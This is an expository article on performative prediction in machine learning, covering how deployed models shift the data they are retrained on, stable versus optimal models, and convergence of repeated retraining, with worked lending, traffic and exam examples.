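# Performative prediction: models that change the data they are retrained on

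## How a deployed model changes the data it learns from

Performative prediction is the area of machine learning theory that studies predictions that change what they predict. A model learns from past records, and its developers normally assume that future cases will follow the same pattern. People who act on the predictions can break that assumption, because their actions shape the next batch of records. A developer who retrains the model on those records fits it partly to its own effects. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence, such as "I promise", that performs an action instead of describing it.

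Lending is the standard example. If a bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which founded the field when it was first released in 2020, begins with this case. Traffic forecasts work the other way. If a navigation service predicts that a route is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it. On a video platform, if the model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call the traffic forecast self-negating and the video recommendation self-fulfilling, a term that also fits the loan forecast.

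The labels "self-fulfilling" and "self-negating" describe the direction of the effect, not the accuracy of the prediction. A bank that charges risky borrowers more interest may find that they default even more often than it predicted, because its estimate did not account for the extra interest. A self-negating forecast can still be exactly right if the forecaster picks a number that already accounts for the reaction to it. Economists spent much of the twentieth century studying whether such a number exists.

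### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, argued in a book that economic forecasting could not succeed. Some of his arguments applied whether or not a forecast was published. *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (Leonard, 2010) recounts that he thought economic samples too small and too mixed for statistical induction, and the mechanisms behind prices too irregular to yield more than loose laws. The argument that lasted was that people react to forecasts. An astronomer's prediction doesn't move the stars, but consumers who hear an economist's forecast form expectations, act on them and make the forecast false. Any widely accepted forecast, in words quoted in *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock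 Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes rides through to Dover, Moriarty will catch him there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can work that out too, so Holmes should stay on, and the reasoning continues without end.

Two papers from 1954 showed that the regress can stop. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered the price of a commodity. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). Morgenstern may not have been their immediate target. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, reads both papers as responses to the debate that the sociologist Robert Merton started in 1948 with his work on self-fulfilling prophecies. Simon had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, according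 to Perdomo (2025) in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the forecaster keeps to himself and which therefore change nothing. If a forecaster announces a price P, suppliers base their expectations on it, and the resulting market price is a function of the announced price, R(P). The public prediction is correct if R(P) = P.

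Simon's version of the argument concerns a single number, the share of the vote ŷ that a pollster forecasts for a candidate. Let R(ŷ) be the share that the candidate receives after voters have read the forecast. Since both shares lie between 0 and 1, the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ is zero or positive when ŷ = 0 and zero or negative when ŷ = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that the result never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, the gap must equal zero for some forecast ŷ\*. Then R(ŷ\*) = ŷ\*, and the forecast comes true after publication. On a graph of R, this is a point where the curve meets the diagonal of the square, which any continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several outcomes at once.

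Suppose a navigation service's congestion forecast for a side road is self-negating. The road would run at 80% of its capacity if the service forecast it empty, and every ten points of forecast congestion reduce the actual load by six points. A forecast of ŷ therefore produces a load of R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.6ŷ. A forecast of 0 produces a load of 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 produces 0.32, and a forecast of 0.5 produces a load equal to the forecast.

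The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that to compute it, the forecaster must know R, including how far the public will believe the announcement. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. This seems too optimistic, given how much R has to include.

The theorem's other weak point is its assumption of continuity. Suppose that every driver uses the same app, and that all of them take the side road when its forecast load is below one half and none of them otherwise. Then R drops from 1 to 0 at one half, and no forecast comes true. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), citing Henshel, reports the view that real social reactions are so rarely continuous that the theorem hardly ever applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed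 for a general model of exchange under uncertainty that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. By 1986, Grunberg's *Predictability and Reflexivity* claimed only that in most cases of self-defeating prediction there is, conceptually, at least one correct prediction.

Perdomo has since shown that a forecaster who accepts a weaker notion of correctness needs neither continuity nor knowledge of R. The forecaster may randomise, and the errors need only average out, both overall and under a chosen collection of tests that weight cases by their features and by the forecast they received. In the example of the jumping road, the service could toss a coin between a forecast of 0.5 and one slightly below it. The road is then empty half the time and full half the time, so the average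 load is one half, and a test that does not distinguish the two forecasts detects no error. Perdomo's method requires only that outcomes stay within a bounded range and that the forecaster can publish forecasts and observe the resulting outcomes. With suitable algorithms, the average error after n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Forecasts can be correct in this sense and still be of little use. If an event happens with exactly the probability that the forecaster announces, every forecast is correct on average. This includes a constant forecast of one half, which gives no information about the outcome and has an average squared error of 1/4. A forecast of 1 would have made the event certain and had no error. Perdomo proves that forecasts which pass every test in a very rich collection can still have the largest error of any available forecast. A forecaster therefore needs some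 measure of quality besides whether the forecast comes true, and in machine learning the loss function provides one.

### From a fixed distribution to a distribution map

Supervised learning, the ordinary setting for predictive models, starts from pairs z = (x, y). The features x are what the developer knows about a case beforehand, such as an applicant's income and debts. The outcome y is what the developer wants to predict, for instance whether the applicant defaults. A model with parameters θ (a list of numbers, say the weight of each feature) turns x into a prediction f_θ(x), and a loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores that prediction against the outcome. A common choice is the squared loss, (y − f_θ(x))². The risk of a model is its expected loss on cases drawn from a distribution D:

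Risk(θ, D) = E_{z∼D}[ℓ(z; θ)]

Training means choosing the θ with the smallest risk, which is called risk minimisation. In practice, a developer has only a sample from D and averages the loss over that sample. The theory assumes that D does not depend on the model, so the same applicants, with the same chances of default, would apply whichever model the bank used.

Perdomo and colleagues changed only this assumption, replacing the fixed D with a distribution map, a function that assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of features and outcomes that appears once someone deploys θ. Two banks that start with identical customers and deploy different models will later hold different records, each drawn from its own D(θ). Readers who know causal inference can think of D(θ) as the result of an intervention that sets the model to θ. The developer usually does not know the map and learns about it by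 deploying models and collecting the resulting data.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that in the economics work of 1954, one central forecast moved one aggregate, such as a price, while in performative prediction a model makes a separate prediction for each individual, and the features may shift as well as the outcomes. The newer framework also allows for models too simple to predict perfectly even when their predictions are kept private. This is why a stable model, which retraining would leave unchanged, can differ from an optimal model, which has the lowest loss on the data it produces.

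### How far the data can move

No general result about retraining is possible if a tiny change in the model can throw the data anywhere. Perdomo and colleagues therefore put a bound on the reaction, which they call sensitivity. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖₂

The right-hand side contains the straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters. W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If the two distributions are thought of as piles of earth of equal weight, W₁ is the least total work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where the work for each load is its weight times the distance it is carried.

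Suppose that under one lending model half of the applicants hold one credit card and half hold two, and that under a second model a quarter hold one and three quarters hold two. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving a quarter of the applicants by one card, so the distance between the distributions is 0.25. If that quarter instead moved from one card to five, each would move by four cards and the distance would be 1. If the two models' parameters are 0.5 apart, the sensitivity ε must be at least 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 in the first case and at least 1/0.5 = 2 in the second. Overall, ε must be at least as large as the largest such ratio over all pairs of models. When ε is 0, the distribution is the same under every model, and the problem is ordinary supervised learning.

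The bound is exact for one simple family of distributions. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a synthetic pricing data set in which the observations follow a bell-shaped distribution centred at μ₀ − εθ. Changing θ shifts the distribution without altering its shape, so the earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions is exactly ε times the change in θ.

Sensitivity is stricter than the continuity condition from 1954, because it rules out jumps and also limits how steeply the data may respond. But it is easier to satisfy than the example of the jumping road might suggest, because it applies to a population. A single applicant may react abruptly when a cutoff reaches her, but if the applicants are well spread out, a small shift in the cutoff reaches only a few of them and the overall distribution changes only a little.

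### What the map leaves out

The distribution map depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model at two different dates must give the same distribution, whatever models came in between. The map describes the distribution after people have finished adjusting to the model, but doesn't specify how long they take. Kehrenberg and colleagues put this at hours for drivers and possibly years for loan applicants, who first have to work out how the model treats them. In a variant by Brown and colleagues, the next distribution depends on the current one as well as on the deployed model. This allows for cases where, for instance, applicants can improve their finances only by a limited amount in each period.

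The map also treats deployment as the only cause of change in the data. Data can shift for other reasons, and the general term for a target that drifts over time, whatever the cause, is concept drift. A recession and a bank's own pricing can both push up defaults, and the bank cannot tell which is responsible from the default rate alone. The usual response to either is to retrain. A recession raises defaults whichever model the bank uses, so the bank only has to catch up. But if its own pricing is responsible, its choice of the next model also determines what that model will have to predict. Perdomo and colleagues chose the narrower scope deliberately, because work on concept drift had struggled to agree on a common language and objective, and they could avoid that difficulty by letting the deployed model determine the distribution.

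Another simplification is that D depends on the model's exact parameters, as if applicants could read them, when most people see the predictions at best. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set in which researchers deployed a series of models in the real world and recorded the distribution each one produced. Collecting such data would be expensive and sometimes unethical. Experiments on performative prediction instead use invented distributions or add an invented reaction to a real, static data set. They can test whether an algorithm copes with a given reaction, but they are much weaker evidence about how people react.

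### Features, outcomes, or both

The reaction that researchers most often build in is strategic classification, in which people alter their features so that a model will classify them favourably. Each person starts with features x_base and an outcome y_base, and then picks new features:

x = the x′ that maximises u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x_base), while y = y_base

Here u is the benefit of presenting features x′ to the model, and c is the cost of changing to them. Let an approved loan be worth 1 and let the cost be the square of the distance moved. An applicant half a unit short of the cutoff will move, at a cost of 0.25, but one who is two units short will not, since the cost would be 4. Changing a date of birth has infinite cost because it is impossible. In this setup, moving doesn't change an applicant's true risk of default, so the bank sees applicants who look better but repay no better than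 before.

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, because its formula for how people respond to a classifier defines a distribution map. But performative prediction also covers changes that aren't strategic, such as drivers crowding a recommended road without trying to manipulate the prediction.

Outcome performativity is the opposite extreme, in which the features stay the same and only the outcomes respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give those students extra help. The help changes a student's chance of graduating but not their past grades. The strict definition also requires that each person's outcome depend only on that person's own features and prediction. The school example meets this condition only roughly, since help for one student may leave less for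 another.

Of the three opening examples, recommendation comes closest to outcome performativity. Displaying an item prominently changes the chance of a click, while the visitor's record stays the same before and after the page loads. Over a longer period the description fits less well, because recommendations also shape preferences, and what people watched last month is likely to be among next month's features. The traffic forecast also affects an outcome, the travel time, but it violates the condition that each case depends only on its own prediction, because one driver's delay depends on what the service told all the others. If the service takes current traffic as an input, the diverted cars soon affect the features too.

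A lending model changes the data through both channels. The higher interest rate changes the outcome for an applicant whose features stay the same, and applicants who learn how the model works change their payment patterns, which are among the features. Kehrenberg and colleagues think the bank could perhaps deal with the first effect by making the interest rate an input to the prediction, but they consider the second harder to fix. The bank will see the new payment patterns in the next round of applications, but it may not know for years whether those applicants have become safer to lend to.

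## Stable models and optimal models

A bank can compute a new lending model's loss on the records that the current model produced, but once it deploys that model, it will experience the loss on the records that the new model produces. Perdomo and colleagues used this difference to define two standards of success.

### Definitions

The decoupled risk is the expected loss of a model θ′ on the data that appear once someone deploys a model θ:

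DPR(θ, θ′) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ′)]

The first argument is always the deployed model and the second is the model under evaluation. If they are the same model, the result is the performative risk, which is the loss that the deployer incurs after putting θ into use:

PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ)

A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ_PS produces:

DPR(θ_PS, θ_PS) ≤ DPR(θ_PS, θ′) for every θ′

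A developer who deploys a stable model, collects the new data and retrains gets the same model back. A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

PR(θ_PO) ≤ PR(θ) for every θ

A table of decoupled risks, with a row for each deployed model and a column for each model under evaluation, shows the difference between stable and optimal models. The diagonal cells, where the deployed and evaluated models are the same, contain the performative risks. A model is stable if its diagonal cell is the lowest in its row, and optimal if that cell is the lowest on the diagonal. An optimal model therefore never has a higher performative risk than a stable one.

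Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to verify than optimality. A developer who has deployed θ can fill in its whole row, because any model can make predictions for the same records. To check optimality, the developer needs the rest of the diagonal, which depends on data from models that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because nothing in the data contradicts it, even though a better model may exist.

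Some problems have no stable model. In the earlier side road example, every driver uses the road when its forecast load is below one half, and nobody uses it otherwise. Perdomo and colleagues study the same response with squared loss. The best forecast for a full road is 1, which empties it, and the best forecast for an empty road is 0, which fills it, so no forecast is stable. A forecast of one half is still optimal, with a loss of 1/4. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the distribution map has a finite sensitivity, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters come from a closed, bounded and convex set.

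### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the two definitions with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the outcome Y equals 1 with probability 1/2 + μX + bθX. The model forecasts this probability as 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error. μ measures how strongly the feature predicts the outcome when forecasts have no influence. The feedback coefficient b is the change in the average outcome when the forecast rises by one unit.

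The coin can represent a student's exam result. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) suggest in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a student who learns that a model predicts a poor result may stop studying and then do worse. Let X = 1 stand for students with good past marks, X = −1 for students with bad ones, and Y = 1 for a pass.

If a school deploys θ, the pass rate among students with X = 1 is p = 1/2 + μ + bθ. The expected squared loss of any forecast is the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), plus the squared difference between the forecast and p. For students with X = −1 the signs flip and the loss is the same. The decoupled risk is therefore

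DPR(θ, θ′) = 1/4 − (μ + bθ)² + (μ + bθ − θ′)²

To find the stable model, hold the deployed θ fixed and choose the best θ′. Only the last term contains θ′, and it vanishes when θ′ = μ + bθ, so this is the model that retraining returns. Stability requires that θ′ equal θ, which gives θ = μ + bθ and hence

θ_PS = μ/(1 − b)

To find the optimal model, set θ′ equal to θ before minimising:

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2b)θ²

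The derivative, −2μ + 2(1 − 2b)θ, is zero at

θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2b)

This is a minimum as long as b is below one half. If b = 0, both formulas give μ, the answer of ordinary supervised learning. The table shows the results for μ = b = 0.2, along with the model a developer would fit to data collected before there were any forecasts.

| Model | θ | Forecast at X = 1 | True rate at X = 1 | Variance of outcome | Squared forecast error | Performative risk |
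|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any forecasts | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The stable model forecasts the pass rate exactly. The optimal model is off by almost seven percentage points but has the lower loss. Its exaggerated forecasts raise the pass rate of the stronger students from 75% to 76.7% and reduce that of the weaker students from 25% to 23.3%. Outcomes that are closer to certain are easier to predict, and the resulting fall in variance (0.0086) is larger than the loss added by the forecast error (0.0044).

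The example also shows that neither property implies the other. The stable model is not optimal, since its performative risk is higher. The optimal model is not stable, because a school that deployed it and retrained would get θ = 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.267. This new model has a loss of only 0.1789 on the existing data, but its milder forecasts would move students less. After deployment its loss would be 0.186, higher than before the school retrained. Further rounds of retraining would bring the school to the stable model.

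With a self-negating forecast, the optimal model errs in the other direction. If b = −0.2 and μ = 0.2, the stable forecast at X = 1 is 0.667, which again matches the true rate. The optimal forecast is 0.643, while the true rate is 0.671. A strong forecast here pushes outcomes back towards an even chance, which makes them less predictable, so a deployer who wants predictable outcomes does better by understating.

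### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk to show where a low loss comes from. If φ is the currently deployed model and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)]

The first term is the loss of θ on the current data, and reducing it is called learning. The bracket is the change in loss caused by deploying θ, which changes the data, and reducing it is called steering.

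The equation holds for any two models because DPR(φ, θ) cancels out. It is useful for showing where an improvement comes from. Suppose a school uses the stable model and considers switching to the optimal one. On the current data the loss would rise from 0.1875 to 0.1944, so a developer who tested the replacement on existing records would reject it. After deployment the data would shift and the loss would fall by 0.0111, to 0.1833. The optimal model's whole advantage over the stable one therefore comes from steering, and its worse fit offsets part of the gain.

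A stable model can also change the data. In the example, students react to the stable model's forecasts, which lowers its loss to 0.1875, from 0.2125 on data unaffected by forecasts. Retraining ignores this effect when choosing between models, whereas minimising the performative risk takes it into account. How much a deployer could gain by changing the data depends on its influence. A navigation service with few users can hardly change the traffic, so it can improve only by learning to predict the traffic better.

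### Optimal for the deployer

"Optimal" refers to the deployer's loss, which may leave out everything that matters to the people affected. In the exam example, the optimal model lowers the weaker students' chance of passing, and this reduces the squared loss because their failures become easier to predict.

Strategic classification can produce a starker conflict. Suppose that applicants with a credit score of at least 10 always repay and those below 10 always default. As before, a loan is worth 1 to each applicant, and raising a score by d points costs d². If the bank sets its cutoff at 10, applicants with scores from 9 up to 10 raise them to 10, and the bank lends to people who will default. The bank can avoid every error by setting the cutoff at 11, because applicants who started at 10 or above can reach it for no more than the loan is worth to them, and those who started lower cannot.

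No cutoff can beat this one, since its loss is zero. But creditworthy applicants who start between 10 and 11 now have to pay to raise their scores, even though the higher scores give the lender no new information about them. An applicant who starts at exactly 10 spends the full value of the loan. Social burden is the cost that deserving applicants must bear to be accepted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a result by Jagadeesan and colleagues that, across a broad class of assumptions about how people behave, the standard assumption of perfectly rational applicants leads to the optimal rule with the highest social burden.

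Miller and colleagues accept that in areas such as credit scoring and election forecasting, the loss function should weigh accuracy against such side effects. The deployer chooses the loss function, and the optimal model will account for these effects if the deployer includes them, but the definition of optimality does not require this.

### The advantage of moving first

The cutoff of 11 works because the bank commits to it before applicants respond. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and one or more followers respond. The usual example is two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the leader produces 6 units, the follower's most profitable response is to produce 3. The price is then 3 and the leader earns 18. If both firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16.

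The leader keeps its advantage only if it sticks to its choice. Once the follower has chosen 3 units, the leader could earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5 if the follower stayed at 3. But the follower would expand to 3.75, and the leader would earn only 16.9. If the firms kept adjusting to each other, they would end at 4 units each. Retraining the optimal exam model follows the same pattern. The school's new model does better on the data at hand but worse after deployment, and repeated retraining leads to the stable model.

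Performative prediction can be viewed as a Stackelberg game in which the deployer leads by choosing θ and the population responds with D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues show that in strategic classification the performatively optimal models are exactly the leader's best choices in this game. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous choices, where each side's choice is best given the other's. A deployer who retrains treats the population's last response as fixed and so gives up the advantage of leading.

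The comparison is limited because, outside strategic classification, the population need not be maximising anything. The students in the exam example, for instance, are not doing so when they lose heart. More importantly, the leader in an economic model knows how the followers will decide and can calculate its best move, whereas a deployer usually doesn't know the distribution map.

### When the two are close

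If the stable model were always nearly optimal, a deployer could retrain and ignore the difference. Perdomo and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between any stable model and any optimal one:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖₂ ≤ 2L_zε/γ

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. L_z, the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the data, is the most that a fixed model's loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The constant γ measures the strong convexity of the loss, which is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best fit. A model at distance d from the best fit to some data has a loss on those data at least γd²/2 higher than that of the best fit.

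The proof compares how much worse the optimal model fits the stable model's data with how much it can lower its loss by changing the data. Let d be the distance between the two models. The stable model is the best fit to its own data, so the optimal model's loss on that data is higher by at least γd²/2. Deploying the optimal model instead moves the data by at most εd, which can reduce its loss by at most L_zεd. The optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so this reduction must be at least as large as the extra loss on the stable model's data. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

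The argument also limits the difference in performative risk. The stable model's risk exceeds the optimal model's by at most L_zεd, the most that the optimal model can gain from steering, and therefore by at most 2(L_zε)²/γ. Halving the sensitivity ε divides this last limit by four.

In the exam example, ε = b = 0.2 and γ = 2, and L_z = 1 if all forecasts lie between 0 and 1. The bound on the distance is 0.2, while the true distance is 0.083. Since θ can range from 0 to 0.5, this bound is informative but not precise. The bound on the difference in risk is 0.04, about ten times the true difference. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining on a credit-scoring problem with two features that applicants could alter. When the sensitivity was small, retraining settled close to the optimum.

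The bound is loose when L_z is large or γ is small. Under the squared loss, L_z grows with the errors, so it can be very large if the data or the parameters vary widely. A loss function that is nearly flat around its minimum has a small γ. The sensitivity counts all movement in the data, including movement that does not affect the loss. Miller and colleagues argue that in many settings these quantities make the bound uninformative.

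### When the stable model is the worst

Their main example shows how bad a stable model can be. If someone deploys θ, every data point equals εθ. The loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −β θ·z + (γ/2)‖θ‖²

The first part rewards a model for pointing in the same direction as the data, and the second penalises large parameters. β is the smoothness of the loss, a limit on how fast its gradient can change as the data move. On data from a deployed θ, the best fit is (εβ/γ)θ. The multiplier ρ = εβ/γ can be called the influence ratio, and if it is below 1, repeated retraining shrinks the parameters towards zero, the only stable model. But the performative risk is

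PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)‖θ‖²

If ρ is above one half, the factor in brackets is negative, and every other model has a lower risk than zero does. A stable model can therefore have the highest performative risk of all models, even when the influence ratio is in the range where retraining is guaranteed to converge.

Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ be a single number between −10 and 10. Suppose a developer starts at θ = 10, where the performative risk is −25, the lowest possible. (The loss in this example can be negative, and only differences matter.) Retraining gives θ = 7.5, which has a loss of −28.1 on the existing data but −14.1 after deployment. The next round gives θ = 5.6 and a loss of −7.9 after deployment. Each round improves the fit to the existing data but raises the loss after deployment, which approaches 0. The gap between 0 and the lowest possible risk grows without limit as the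 range of θ widens.

The distance bound still holds here, since the stable and optimal models are 10 apart and the bound allows 15. But no permitted model is more than 10 from zero, so the bound doesn't rule any of them out.

This can also happen with an ordinary squared loss, as the coin example shows. Let μ = 0, so that the feature is unrelated to the outcome unless forecasts create a link, let b = 0.75, and let θ lie between −1/2 and 1/2. The decoupled risk becomes 1/4 − 1.5θθ′ + θ′², which differs in form from the construction by Miller and colleagues only by the constant. The stable model has θ = 0. It gives every student an even chance of passing and has a performative risk of 0.25, the highest of any model. A model with θ = 1/2 predicts that all students with X = 1 will pass and all others will fail. It is right 87.5% of the time and has a performative risk of 0.125. Because the squared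 loss of a forecast between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1, the gap between the two models' risks can't grow without limit here.

It is not obvious that the school should prefer the optimal model in this case. X might be, for example, whether a student's enrolment number is odd or even. The optimal model makes this meaningless label determine who passes, and the reverse assignment, θ = −1/2, is equally optimal. The stable model is the worst by the deployer's measure because it leaves the students' results to chance.

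Large gaps can also appear when the performative risk is well behaved. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex, or bowl-shaped, if ρ is at most one half and the distribution map satisfies a condition called mixture dominance. This condition requires that any fixed model's loss on the data produced by deploying the average of two models is no higher than the average of its losses on the data produced by deploying each of them separately. When ρ is strictly below one half, the bowl is curved everywhere, so the highest risk can occur only at the edge of the permitted range of models. For some distribution maps, the risk is convex however strongly the deployed model influences the data.

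In one of their examples with such a map, outcomes have a fixed mean m and a standard deviation of εθ, where θ is the forecast. Retraining always returns m, because m is the best guess whatever the spread. With m = 10 and ε = 1, this stable forecast has an average squared error of 100. The optimal forecast is 5, which misses the mean by 5 but halves the standard deviation, and this lowers the average squared error to 50.

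In another example, the outcome's mean equals the forecast and its standard deviation is proportional to the forecast. This could describe a manager who predicts how long jobs will take and workers who, on average, take the predicted time. Every model is stable, so retraining leaves any starting model unchanged. The optimal model predicts that every job will take no time, because the standard deviation is then zero.

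Miller and colleagues also compared methods that aim for stable models with methods that aim for optimal ones, using a credit-scoring simulator. The methods aiming for optimal models were clearly more accurate, even at a sensitivity ε of 0.0001. The researchers take this as evidence that stable models perform worse. However, at that ε, the distance bound allows the stable and optimal models to be 0.1 apart only if L_z is at least 500 times γ, so some of the difference in accuracy may reflect how well the methods had converged.

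Their regression experiment is easier to interpret. Outcomes follow y = w·x + v·θ + noise, where the features x average zero and v·θ is a shift that affects everyone equally. The sensitivity here is the length of v. The methods designed to find stable models came close to the optimum when it was 0.01, but made no progress towards the optimum when it was 100. The stable model is θ = w whatever v is, because a uniform shift doesn't alter the relation between features and outcomes. Its predictions are θ·x with no constant term, so its errors include the whole shift. The optimal model keeps the shift small by using a θ that fits that relation less well. If the developer added a constant term that did not itself affect the outcomes, retraining could set that term equal to the shift, and the stable model would also be optimal.

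## When repeated retraining converges

A developer usually starts from a model that isn't stable, such as one fitted to records from before there were any predictions. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues gave conditions under which the starting point makes no difference. If the loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters and β-smooth, the distribution map is ε-sensitive, and the influence ratio ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, then exactly one stable model exists and repeated retraining converges to it. After t rounds of retraining from a model θ₀, the remaining distance satisfies

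‖θ_t − θ_PS‖₂ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖₂

If the deployed model moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the gradient of the loss (its slope in each parameter) by at most εβ. The gradient changes by at least γ per unit of distance between models, so it returns to zero at a new best fit at most εβ/γ away from the old one. If this ratio is below 1, each change in the model leads to a smaller one in the next round.

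A developer needs at most 10 rounds of retraining to cut the initial distance by a factor of 1,000 if ρ = 0.5, 66 if ρ = 0.9, and 688 if ρ = 0.99. A navigation service could complete 688 rounds, but a bank may never complete 10 if it waits years in each round to see which borrowers default.

Unlike the fixed-point argument of 1954, the theorem also gives a way to find the stable model, and the developer doesn't need to know the distribution map.

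### The proof

Let G(θ) be the model that a developer gets by retraining on the data that results from deploying θ. The proof shows that, for two deployed models θ and φ, G(θ) and G(φ) are closer together than θ and φ are. Let v = G(φ) − G(θ).

On the data from θ, the average gradient is zero at G(θ), because G(θ) is the best fit. (If the best fit lies at the edge of the permitted range, a similar inequality takes the place of this equation.) By strong convexity, the slope in the direction of v grows by at least γ per unit of distance on the way from G(θ) to G(φ). Therefore

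v · E_{z∼D(θ)}[∇ℓ(z; G(φ))] ≥ γ‖v‖²

On the data from φ, the average gradient at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the best fit there. The whole of the left-hand side therefore comes from the difference between the two distributions. The dual form of the Wasserstein distance, due to Kantorovich and Rubinstein, limits such differences. If a function changes by at most K when a data point moves by one unit, its averages under two distributions differ by at most K times the distance W₁ between them. In terms of piles of earth, each load can change the average only in proportion to its weight and the distance it travels. The function here is v · ∇ℓ(z; G(φ)), for which smoothness gives K = β‖v‖. Since W₁ is at most ε‖θ − φ‖,

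v · E_{z∼D(θ)}[∇ℓ(z; G(φ))] ≤ εβ‖v‖‖θ − φ‖

Putting the two inequalities together and dividing by γ‖v‖ gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖

If ρ is below 1, G is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem applies. Each round of retraining moves the model at most ρ times as far as the round before, so the total distance moved is finite and the sequence converges. The limit is a model that G leaves unchanged, which is a stable model. There is only one stable model, because G would bring any two closer together, which is impossible if it leaves both unchanged. Setting φ = θ_PS and applying the inequality t times gives the rate in the theorem.

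### A travel-time forecast

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a service that makes self-negating forecasts of travel time on a fixed route. Suppose the journey normally takes 18 minutes, and each minute added to the forecast takes half a minute off the actual time. The feedback coefficient b is then −0.5, and the actual time is 27 − 0.5 × forecast. With squared loss and a single number to forecast, retraining means announcing the last average travel time. The table compares this route with one where drivers react more strongly and the actual time is 40 − 1.2 × forecast.

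| Round | Forecast if the time is 27 − 0.5 × forecast | Forecast if the time is 40 − 1.2 × forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 17.75 | 15.04 |
| 4 | 18.13 | 21.95 |
| 5 | 17.94 | 13.66 |

For the squared loss, β = γ = 2, so ρ equals ε, which is the absolute value of b. On the first route, ρ is 0.5. The forecast starts 2 minutes above its stable value of 18, then falls to 1 minute below it, then rises to half a minute above it. The second route also has a stable forecast, of about 18.2 minutes, but ρ is 1.2, so each round of retraining moves the service's forecast 20% further from it.

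The theorem depends only on the size of the reaction, not its direction. If a forecast were self-fulfilling, with an actual time of 9 + 0.5 × forecast, retraining from 20 would give 19, 18.5 and 18.25. The error again halves each round, but the forecast approaches 18 from one side.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also include the weather. If rain adds 6 minutes to the first route for any given forecast, the actual time on rainy days is 33 − 0.5 × forecast and the stable forecast is 22. The stable model adds only 4 minutes for rain because its longer forecast keeps some drivers off the route. The stable model is also optimal here because it has no error.

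### What happens without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues show with counterexamples that dropping any one condition can prevent convergence. Their example without strong convexity uses the linear loss ℓ = βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and lets every outcome y equal εθ. A model θ′ then has a loss of εβθθ′ on the data from θ. If θ is positive, the best choice of θ′ is −1, and if θ is negative, it is 1. The only stable model is 0, and from any other starting point retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever. This happens however small ε is, because a linear loss has no curvature and any nonzero slope puts its minimum at one end of the range.

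In the counterexample without smoothness, the loss curves upwards but has a kink, so its slope can jump when the data move slightly. The outcomes again equal εθ, and retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε), which is −5 if ε is 0.1. The counterexample for a ρ of 1 or more uses the squared loss with outcomes of 1 + εθ. If ε = 1, the outcome is always one unit above the forecast, so no forecast is stable. If ε is larger, retraining diverges from every starting point except the stable one.

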